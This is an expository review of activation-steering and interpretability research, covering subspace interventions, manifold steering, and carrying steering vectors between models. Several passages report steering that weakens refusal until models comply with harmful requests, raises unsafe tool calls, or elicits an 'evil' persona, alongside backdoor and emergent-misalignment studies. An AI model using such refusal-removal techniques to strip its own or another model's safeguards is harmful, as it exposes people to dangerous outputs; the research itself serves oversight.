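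A change in behavior still doesn't establish that the model normally uses the subspace. The best evidence is that exchanging the whole MLP had no useful effect and that random weights worked too. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because the MLP could contain two useful signals that normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in many layers. Both groups found a good direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because everything the model computes for a token passes through it.

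### When the map does the work

DAS allows only rotations, but some concepts may not lie along flat directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any reversible map, including curved ones, then under five assumptions such a map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that every input produces a distinct state in each layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that can produce it. The others are that the inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

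The proof works because an unrestricted map can assign states to the algorithm's variables one at a time, like a lookup table. After an exchange, the map can return a state that already leads to the required output. The match then results from the map's flexibility and is not evidence of anything specific about the network.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested them on Pythia, a family of small language models, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct name. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose along with the model's performance. This is a good reason to trust a linear match more than a nonlinear one, but it doesn't prove that models store everything linearly.

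The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Even rotations are not completely safe, because Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could gain some control over random networks if the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful check, and an essential one when the map can be nonlinear.

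### States the model never produces

Exchanging coordinates often creates unnatural states even when the base and source states are both normal. If normal states fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, 1.41 from its center. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that some exchanges will leave the normal region unless it is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. The paper also measures such departures for difference-in-means edits, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that learns the size of the subspace as well as the rotation.

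Leaving the normal region is not always harmful. A change in the null space of all later computation has no effect on the output. The output also stays the same if later layers respond only to a value's sign and the exchange produces an unusual combination without changing that sign.

An intervention can cause harm by activating parts of the network that are inactive in normal operation. Grant and colleagues constructed an example in which a network assigns a state to class A if any of three units is active. Normal A states activate only unit 1 or unit 2, and normal B states activate none. Adding the difference between the class means to one of the B states turns it into an A, but only because it activates unit 3, which no normal state does. A researcher who checked only the classification would conclude that the edit had reproduced the usual mechanism.

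They then extended the example with a context value and a third class, C. The edited B state counts as A while the context value is below 0.75, and as C above it. Without the edit, no state counts as C until the context value exceeds 1.25. The edit therefore passes every test in one range of contexts and fails in another. This failure matters for agents because a long task can create contexts that no short test included.

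Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the DAS training objective that pulls each edited state toward the average of normal states with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought edited states closer to normal ones without reducing accuracy. In artificial tasks, searches that produced edited states closer to normal worked better on classes left out of training. But keeping edited states closer to normal doesn't guarantee that every silent pathway stays inactive, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying harmful departures.

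### Control without explanation

A successful subspace intervention shows that the edit changes behavior on the kinds of inputs tested. For control, it may not matter whether the model normally uses the pathway the edit acts through. *ReFT* suggests that its edits may work by creating new causal pathways, and they can still improve a model. An operator who wants only a particular output can accept this if tests cover the contexts in which the model will run and the other behaviors the edit might affect.

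To explain a model's behavior with a subspace, researchers also need to show that the subspace is part of the model's normal mechanism by finding what writes to it and what reads from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their residual-stream direction. They traced it to the attention heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the position signal. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads were most sensitive, compared with the roughly 0.03 that random directions would typically have.

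Even then, researchers may mislabel the subspace. In BERT, a subspace that appeared to encode a relation between two words turned out to encode the words themselves. This matters for an overseer who wants to use the same subspace for monitoring. The mixed direction in the copying network tracks the input perfectly, but only through neuron 1, which doesn't affect the output. If a fault changed neuron 3, the output would change but the reading along the mixed direction would not.

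## Steering along a curved manifold

An edit to a subspace can set several coordinates at once, but it can also create combinations that the model never produces on its own. Steering along a curved manifold limits where the edited state can end up. Researchers first find where the model's states lie for different values of a concept, such as the days of the week, and then move the state along the curve through them instead of in a straight line across the gaps. This also makes the edit less likely to work through a dormant pathway.

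Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on questions with ordered answers. Steering along a curve moved the model's answer through the intermediate values in order, while steering along a straight line often skipped them. However, the curve has an advantage only between the two ends of a path, and there is little evidence yet that this advantage extends to traits such as honesty.

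### Fitting the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the layer 28 residual stream at the last token. They chose a late layer so that the model would already have computed the answer. They used PCA to reduce the recorded states to 64 dimensions, then averaged them by answer. For example, the average for Wednesday includes the states for "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday."

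Wurgaft and colleagues then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, that passes exactly through every average. The curve closes into a loop for days and months and stays open for letters and ages. A single number, u, gives the position on the curve. For letters and ages, u is the item's place in the known order. For days and months, u is the angle around the loop, which they computed from the activations.

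They fitted a second curve, the behavior manifold, to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words combined. They averaged the lists for each answer and took the square root of each probability, so that the ordinary distance between two lists became the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

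Distances along the two curves correlated closely, at 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less closely with distances along the behavior manifold, at 0.89 for days, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters, and 0.36 for ages.

### Two paths between the same days

Suppose an engineer wants to move the model's answer from Monday to Thursday. If h₀ and h₁ are the average states for these days, and u₀ and u₁ are their positions on the curve, the linear and manifold paths are

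π_lin(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

π_m(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and s is the spline, which converts a position into a state. Linear steering mixes the two states, while manifold steering mixes the two positions and then uses s to convert the result into a state. For example, a third of the way from Monday at position 0 to Thursday at position 3 is position 1, which is Tuesday.

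Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the model scores each day by projecting its state onto that day's position. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or 154 degrees, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 from the center (the cosine of 77 degrees). Everywhere on the circle, at least one day scores 0.90 or more. But at the midpoint of the line, Tuesday and Wednesday score only 0.20 each, and Monday and Thursday score 0.05. An unrelated word with a constant score of 0.3 would score higher there than all seven days.

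Even without such a word, no day dominates there. If probabilities are proportional to e raised to 10 times the score, Tuesday gets 96% at its own position on the circle but never more than about 54% on the line. Shorter moves reduce the problem because the line stays farther from the center, at least 0.62 away for days two steps apart and at least 0.90 for neighboring days.

### Results in Llama

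Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path and inserted each one into the model's computation on 16 questions from the same task. With manifold steering, probability moved steadily from one value to the next. With linear steering, it jumped between values that were not neighbors, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day or month.

To measure how unnatural an output p is, they found the nearest point q on the behavior manifold and computed

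d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

This distance is zero for identical distributions. It is 0.35 between an output split evenly between two days and one that puts all its probability on either day. The sum of the distances over the 50 points is the path's energy, and lower energy means more natural outputs.

| Concept | Number of values | Linear steering | Manifold steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 7 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
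| Months | 12 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 24 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 91 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Manifold steering reduced the energy by a factor of about 2.8 on average. The energy itself varied much more between concepts. Dividing it by 50 gives the average distance per point, which is only 0.02 for days with linear steering. For ages, it is 0.27 with linear steering and still 0.10 with manifold steering, so following the curve did not make the outputs fully natural.

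The two methods also differed in how much of the model's state they replaced. Linear steering replaced the entire residual stream at the chosen token, whereas manifold steering replaced only the 64 dimensions found by PCA and left the rest unchanged. Some of manifold steering's gain may therefore come from changing less of the state rather than from the path it followed.

### From behavior back to activations

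Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked 20 output distributions along the behavior manifold and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line and could change 32 dimensions. If the curve in activation space were irrelevant to behavior, we would have no reason to expect the search to find it.

The resulting paths bent toward the curve. The table shows how well they matched the manifold-steering path, where 1 is a perfect match.

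| Concept | Path found from behavior | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty on states much longer or shorter than those at the endpoints. This penalty could favor a bend, because a straight line across a circle passes through shorter states. The search for days had no penalty and gave a similar result, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the bend. But the match to the curve is loose, particularly for ages, which suggests that states some distance from the curve can produce nearly the same outputs.

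### Grids and a simulated car

Days and ages have an order that the model learned in training. To test an arrangement it could not have learned that way, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words, each from a square next to the previous word's square. After enough words, a model starts to predict words from squares next to the current one, and its activations take on the layout of the grid.

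Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface with two coordinates instead of one. Moving along one coordinate shifted the predicted position vertically with little effect on its horizontal position, and moving along the other did the reverse. Linear steering again jumped between distant squares. A cylinder with 9 × 9 positions gave similar results. This separation would help an operator adjust one property without disturbing another. But they used the true grid coordinates to fit the surface, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could find those coordinates without knowing the layout.

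They tried the same approach on a small network that predicts video frames of Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car must build momentum to escape a valley. They fitted a curve to the network's activations as a function of the car's position. Steering along the curve produced images of the car moving smoothly uphill. Steering along the straight line blurred the car or made its position ambiguous, and then the car jumped to the end.

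Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the behavior manifold, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The images are more convincing evidence than this correlation, because some of the agreement was built in. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated "behavior" in this test from how close an activation was to the average activation for each position, rather than reading it from the images.

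### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a side effect of linear steering that testing only for the intended change would miss. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely followed that distribution, so it had in effect inferred the mean and standard deviation.

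States for different means lay along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues tried to steer states from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding half the difference between the average states for 300 and 700 moved the mean but made the standard deviation much too large. Following a spline kept the standard deviation close to 100.

This could happen if the halfway state produced an equal mixture of the distributions centered on 300 and 700. The mixture's mean would be 500, but its standard deviation would be √(100² + 200²), or about 224. An operator who checked only the mean would think the edit had worked.

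Linear probes identified the mean with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but they did not solve the problem. A probe trained to distinguish two neighboring means worked only near that part of the curve. Steering along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 also distorted the spread. When Sarfati and colleagues combined several probes so that the direction changed along the way, the spread stayed steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

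The recordings also complicate the idea of a natural path. When the numbers in the prompt abruptly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. So the model itself left the curve of constant spread as it moved between the two beliefs. A manifold fitted only to settled beliefs can make such a state look unnatural, even though the model produces it whenever the evidence changes. The objection to the linear edit is that it changed something the operator wanted to keep.

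### How much of the gain comes from the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues' two paths end at the same average state, except in the dimensions that manifold steering leaves alone. An operator who wants the answer "Thursday" can insert the state for Thursday directly, without a path. Each of the 50 points on a path is a separate intervention, so the model never moves along the path. The measured gain therefore matters to someone who wants an intermediate value or a partial effect, but it is not evidence that manifold steering reaches a chosen target more reliably.

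Even for intermediate values, the curve may matter less than the list of values it passes through. Wurgaft and colleagues needed the average state for every day to fit the spline. With those averages, an engineer could steer from Monday to Thursday in three straight lines, through Tuesday and Wednesday. In the circle example, this route never comes closer to the center than 0.90. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the spline only with a single straight line, so their results don't separate the benefit of curvature from the benefit of knowing the average states in between.

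Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct counterevidence in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but made linear steering and the spline change the same 64 dimensions. They also tested their own method, which needs no labeled examples or known order. It trains a small network to assign each activation a code, so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's outputs. It then steers along the path on which the code changes least in total.

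The energies below are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues. The last two rows show how often the target was the model's top answer at the end of the path.

| | Days | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
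| Target reached, line or spline | 29% | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Target reached, learned path | 76% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

When both methods changed the same dimensions, the spline lost almost all of its advantage in naturalness. This supports the suspicion that the original comparison partly measured how much of the state each method replaced. But the test is weak for days and letters, because both methods usually missed the target, and a path that barely affects the output will look natural whatever its shape. Months and ages are more informative because the target was always the most likely output, although its probability was only 13 to 14%. In those cases, the straight line was slightly more natural than the spline.

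The spline still passed through 82% of the intermediate months and 95% of the intermediate ages, while the learned path passed through only 14% of the intermediate ages. The learned path's other results are also hard to interpret because it replaced the whole residual stream. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this replacement accounts for part of its success at reaching targets, and all the versions they restricted to 64 dimensions had almost no effect. They have not yet tested a straight line that replaces the whole stream, a comparison that would show how much the learned path itself contributes.

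### Limiting a straight push

Engineers can also keep a straight steering vector and limit how far it moves each state. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collected states from prompts on which a model showed the desired behavior. For each new state h, they then chose the largest strength α that satisfies

d(h + αv) ≤ ε

where v is the steering vector and d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average of the collected states in units of their spread in each direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of those states fall. If no strength meets the limit, the method uses the one that comes closest.

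Suppose the desired states average 5 along the steering direction with a spread of 1, and the limit is 2. A state at 0 then gets a push of 7, while a state at 4 gets a push of 3, provided both are average in all other directions. Ordinary steering would push both equally. The method moves states to the far edge of the normal region (here, 7), not to its center.

Averaged over seven datasets, this method scored higher than fixed-strength CAA in all six models tested (0.59 against 0.26 in Gemma 2 9B, for example). It did at least as well as CAA in every model on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction from people. Results for refusal were mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored −0.19 against CAA's 0.22. So adjusting the strength to the input helps with some safety-related behaviors, but staying close to normal states doesn't guarantee the intended effect.

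*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also adjusts the steering strength for each state, aiming for the middle of a neighboring "basin", a region within which the model tends to correct small disturbances. This worked better than a carefully tuned fixed strength for switching between Chinese and other languages, particularly on inputs unlike those used for tuning.

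A simpler restriction is to rotate states without changing their length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) supports this only in part. Across seven models, rescaling every state to the same length barely affected how well probes could identify concepts, and probes given only the length performed close to chance. Concepts therefore depend mainly on a state's direction. But at high steering strengths, length could determine whether the model remained usable, so keeping it fixed is not always best.

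Some failures of linear steering may have nothing to do with a curved manifold. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) reports that CAA vectors contain a small component along "sharp" directions, in which a slight change to the vector has an unusually large effect on behavior. Steering along these directions alone moved 53 to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the condition. Removing the component typically shortened the vector by less than 3% and barely changed its direction. If this component causes many of the failures, the remedy is to remove it from the straight vector, which is much easier than mapping the manifold.

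### Learning what normal activity looks like

Fitting a spline requires labeled points for one concept at a time. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a diffusion model on one billion unlabeled activations from ordinary web text. The model, a kind of network used in many image generators, learns during training to remove random noise mixed into the activations.

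Luo and colleagues correct a steered activation by mixing it with an equal share of noise and using the network to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise obscures the details that made the activation abnormal, and the network fills in more typical ones. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the intended change. The correction itself does little harm. When applied to unsteered activations in Llama 8B, it raised the language model's prediction error by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an SAE's reconstructions.

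The correction improved the trade-off between expressing a concept and writing fluently for positive sentiment, for 500 randomly chosen SAE features, and for three persona traits, including "evil". Fluency could still be low under strong steering. In one comparison for the evil persona, the correction allowed a strength of 3 instead of 2 at the same fluency score, which was only 34 out of 100.

For Llama 8B, the procedure also takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model itself, because the diffusion model has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times for every token. Because the procedure treats each token separately, a corrected state may be normal by itself and still not fit with the states of the tokens around it.

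Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, also trained a network to make the edits, but rewarded it for the text that results and not for normal activations. The network takes a written description of a concept and the current state h, and outputs a velocity v, the direction and speed in which to move. Repeating this N times gives a path:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Here c is the description and T sets the strength. If v were constant, the result would be an ordinary steering vector. The network can instead produce a different direction at each step and for each token.

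After training on about 16,000 concepts, the method could steer toward new ones from their descriptions alone. On AxBench, it scored 1.015 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. The gap was much smaller in Gemma 2 9B, at 1.113 compared with 1.091. Most earlier steering methods had scored well below prompting on this benchmark.

Jin and colleagues found that the paths bend, with early steps pointing in quite different directions from later ones. Using one step instead of three lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.837. They conclude that effective steering needs curved paths. However, the language model receives only the final state, not the path. More steps also give the steering network more computation, which could improve its choice of endpoint. Nothing in the training required the path or the endpoint to stay on the manifold. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for edits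 that adapt to the input, but not for following the shape of normal activity.

### Personas and traits

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, extended the search for curved manifolds to personas, which are less orderly than days or ages. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and averaged the activations for each persona over 40 questions about personality. They estimated that the averages occupy 15 to 23 dimensions, so a single curve could not represent them. A path between two personas runs through a chain of similar ones.

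One test of whether distance along such paths reflects behavior used sets of three personas. The second behaved similarly to the first, while the third's behavior was at least three times as far from the first's as the second's was. A distance measure was right when it put the second persona, not the third, closer to the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and path distance 68.2% (chance is 50%). A flat measure that weights directions by how much personas vary along them reached 64.3%, so curvature explains only part of the gain. These accuracies are also modest, given how much the third persona's behavior differed.

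When Xu and colleagues steered between personas, the curved path produced more coherent intermediate personas than the straight line. The advantage was greatest where the two paths differed most, as we would expect if the manifold's shape matters. But blending two personas coherently is a different goal from raising one trait by a chosen amount without changing the rest.

Wurgaft and colleagues say their method has not been tested on refusal, flattery or persuasion, or for steering over more than one token. Days and ages are more convenient to study than such traits. Tuesday, for example, always comes between Monday and Wednesday, and the model names it in a single word, so researchers can label the states and check the result. Honesty has no agreed scale. A white lie, a misleading omission and a fabricated source may differ in kind as well as degree, and it can take a whole conversation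 to tell them apart. Researchers need to show that the model's states for honesty form a curve before they can steer along it.

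## Whether a control handle carries over to another model

Mapping a model's states for a trait like honesty would take many labeled examples, and engineers would have to collect them again for every model unless the map carries over. A second model may differ from the first only in its seed (the random numbers that set its starting weights), or it may differ in size, belong to another family, or be a later version of the first with extra training. Safaie and colleagues matched activity across monkeys but did not try one monkey's intervention in another. Researchers can test this directly in artificial networks by applying one model's intervention to another.

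### Shared dynamics with different geometry

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered four architectures, two nonlinear functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization, with 30 seeds for each combination. In one task, a network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to remember the latest pulse on each.

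Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks using PCA and CCA, the combination used on the monkey data, and found systematic differences in geometry between architectures and between nonlinear functions. They then located each network's fixed points, the states where activity stays put until an input moves it. The memory task has eight possible answers (2³), and the networks had a stable fixed point for each, roughly at the corners of a cube. After an input pulse, unstable fixed points between the corners routed activity to the correct corner. The pattern of routes was very similar in all the architectures.

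An engineer who knows this pattern knows what a push can achieve. For example, changing one remembered pulse means moving to a neighboring corner. But the pattern doesn't specify the direction to that corner in a new network's activity space, so the engineer still has to find the direction or translate it from another network.

The agreement was less complete in a task that required adding up one of two noisy inputs. All the architectures kept the running total along a line of fixed points, but the simplest used a single dimension and the others used several. In the same task, CCA similarity was sometimes higher between an untrained network and a trained one than between two trained networks with different nonlinear functions. A high CCA score can therefore reflect a network's design more than what it has learned.

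### Neurons and sparse features in different training runs

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some had general functions, such as switching off an attention head or changing the uncertainty of the next-token prediction.

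*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and over 80% still had counterparts at later checkpoints. Ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse. However, the ablations do not test whether amplifying a neuron and amplifying its counterpart in another model would change behavior in the same way.

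If 5% of neurons have counterparts in a second training run, only about one of the 23 neurons in the "Texas" circuit would have one. The real number could be higher, because Arora and colleagues chose neurons with clear descriptions, which universal neurons tend to have. Either way, a handle made of particular neurons is unlikely to work in a model retrained from scratch.

The dictionary of sparse features can also change even when the model does not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different seeds. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, depended more on the seed than an older type did, even at equal sparsity.

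A feature missing from the second dictionary may still be a usable direction in the model. Engineers who have found a good direction can save it and add it to the model's activations without any dictionary. They can't assume that a new dictionary will contain the same feature, or that its absence means the model has lost the concept.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, converted whole feature dictionaries between models of the same family. The converted dictionaries described the larger model's activations worse than dictionaries trained on that model, but using one as a starting point reduced the compute needed to train a good dictionary by 30 to 50% in one pair of models. Features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. One GPT-2 Small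 feature that switches off an attention head did the same in GPT-2 Medium, but there it also activated attention, a side effect that an operator would have missed by testing only in the smaller model.

### Translating a direction

To carry a steering vector between unrelated models, researchers run both on the same texts and fit a linear map from the states of model A to those of model B:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

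A steering vector d is a difference between two states, so b cancels and the translated vector is Md. A probe needs a different translation. Suppose model B has the same two coordinates as model A, except that the first is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A probe that adds A's two coordinates becomes (0.5, 1), because it must halve B's first coordinate to give the same score.

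In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues carried vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behavior) between models of up to 3 billion parameters, using maps trained on data from each task. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) credit this work as an early demonstration of such transfer. They tested how much the choice of data matters, using 11 models from five families with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

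They computed a refusal direction in one model as the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions. They translated the direction, added it to another model, and counted how often that model refused harmless requests. Their measure of success is

recovery = (E_carried − E_none) / (E_own − E_none)

where E is the refusal rate with the carried direction, with no steering, or with the target's own direction. If these rates are 42%, 2% and 82%, recovery is 50%. The table shows averages over 100 ordered pairs of models.

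| Texts used to fit the map | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 600 math problems | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine sources | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions | 102% |
| Random direction instead of a carried one | 1% |

With the extra instructions, a direction from the smallest Llama (1 billion parameters) worked in the 70-billion-parameter Llama as well as the larger model's own direction did. Recovery was just as high between model families as within them. With ordinary questions alone, recovery depended heavily on the target model, averaging 12% in Qwen2.5-7B and 81% in Gemma-2-2B.

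Armstrong and colleagues explain the role of the data with a coverage score, c. The regression shrinks each component of a direction by the factor v/(v + λ), where v measures how much the training states vary along that component and λ is the penalty on large weights. A component along which v is nine times λ keeps 90% of its length, and one along which the states never vary disappears. The score c is the length of the shrunken direction divided by its original length. If the two models' states are linearly related, the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

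sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Ordinary questions gave a coverage of 0.88 for refusal, which allows an angle of up to 28 degrees even when κ is 1. Adding the full set of 512 harmful and harmless instructions raised coverage to 0.995 and lowered this limit to 6 degrees. Refusal tests with coverage of at least 0.95 averaged 99% recovery, while those below 0.8 averaged 4%. Engineers can compute the score before trying the direction in the target.

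### Results between sizes and families

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts, without examples of the concept. Steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment, transferred between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance accuracy. Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text. The difference between probes and steering is also smaller on a scale that doesn't level off near perfect accuracy, where the probes kept 65 to 79%.

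Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, restricted the map between models to a rotation. For each word, they found the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 others across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

Murphy and Brostow compared steering's side effects on other words. Steering toward "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across about 2,500 words, the side effects of directions carried over from the first model correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the target model's own directions, close to the 0.78 to 0.85 for an unrestricted linear map. But when each model used its own direction for the same word, the two models' side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.68, depending on how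 the researchers built the directions. So even when a direction carries over well, the side effects recorded in the first model can be a poor guide to those in the second.

The same method carried directions from text-only language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. Adding the difference between "elephant" and "dog" to half of an image of two dogs made the model report an elephant in that half only. Across many such object pairs, this kind of substitution worked 92% of the time. Transfer was much weaker between language models and image classifiers never trained on text, where the transferred directions had 20 to 23% of the effect of the target's own directions.

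How well a control handle carries over can vary widely even within a model family. Chen and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B to answer in different languages. Vectors carried between the two models worked about as well as the target model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages.

The choice of layers also matters. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) used directions from Llama 3.2 1B to weaken refusal in other models and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests. When the method learned which layers correspond, two larger Llamas complied 84 and 89% of the time, but two Qwen models complied only 20 and 29% of the time. Pairing layers at the same relative depth gave about 2% in both Llamas and 52% in the smaller Qwen. Armstrong and colleagues paired layers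 this way in almost all their refusal tests and found no penalty for transferring between model families. The two studies used different maps and measured different outcomes, so it is unclear why they disagree.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested models that can call software tools, so their study is the closest to overseeing agents. They counted unsafe calls, such as one that filtered out job candidates from poor neighborhoods. They built a direction from a smaller model's behavior, transferred it to a larger model using a map fitted on harmless inputs, and chose its strength by testing the larger model. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of unsafe calls.

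| Smaller and larger model | Increase, larger model's own direction | Increase, carried direction | Reduction, carried direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 0.9 | 76.0 | Not tested |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 7.4 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 76.8 | 27.5 | 35.2 |

The carried direction was far stronger than the larger Qwen's own direction but far weaker than the larger Llama's own. Qwen rarely made unsafe calls by itself, so its behavior may have provided too few examples to build a good direction. For the larger Llama, the reduction in unsafe calls ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which AI model judged them. Performance on ordinary tool-use tasks changed by less than 3 points.

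### Could the map create the agreement?

Steering transfer is a stricter test of agreement between models than CCA, because researchers first fit a map from one model to the other and then check whether a steering direction sent through that map changes the target model's behavior. But the data used to fit the map can still contain information about the behavior being tested.

Suppose every harmful prompt produces the state (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B, and every harmless prompt produces (0, 0) in both. A regression on these states maps A's refusal direction onto B's, even if the models share only the ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This may largely explain the 102% recovery. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built inside the target from the same 32 instructions reached 97%, so the map was hardly needed. The 54% recovery with ordinary questions,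 though lower, is better evidence that the models share structure.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. They took a direction that identifies correct answers to science questions and transferred it to the target model with a map fitted on candidate answers without correctness labels. The transferred direction recovered 88% of the accuracy gain from the target's own direction, while the main direction of variation in the target's states for the same unlabeled answers gave no gain. Since the map was fitted without labels, the models probably represent the distinction between right and wrong answers in similar ways. However, Armstrong and colleagues used the transferred direction only to score answers, not to steer.

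A random direction is a useful control, but a steering vector can outperform it too easily because a model may barely respond to most directions. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two controls. One draws random directions from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. The other reverses the signs of a random subset of the differences between paired examples before averaging all the differences. This keeps the examples and the method of building the vector but removes the vector's consistent connection with the behavior. The control is imperfect because the resulting vector may still overlap with the real one.

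Such controls change the interpretation of some successful transfers. In the larger Llama, Bonás and colleagues found that a direction built with scrambled labels raised the rate of unsafe calls by 46.5 points, while the transferred direction raised it by 27.5. Random directions changed the rate by less than 2 points. The increase therefore depended on a direction the model responds to, but not necessarily one that represents unsafe behavior.

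Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar problem in four small models finetuned on insecure code, which made them insert code into unrelated answers. Directions carried from one model to another substantially reduced this in 6 of 12 ordered pairs, by 13 to 46 answers out of 115. In all six, at least one random or perpendicular direction of the same length achieved half the reduction or more. Within three of the four models, such controls had almost no effect, while the model's own direction worked. The carried vectors may have been much longer than the models' own, so that adding any vector of that length disrupted the behavior. Syed also fitted each map on only 115 prompts. With well over a thousand coordinates, a linear map can fit so few prompts almost perfectly even if the models are unrelated.

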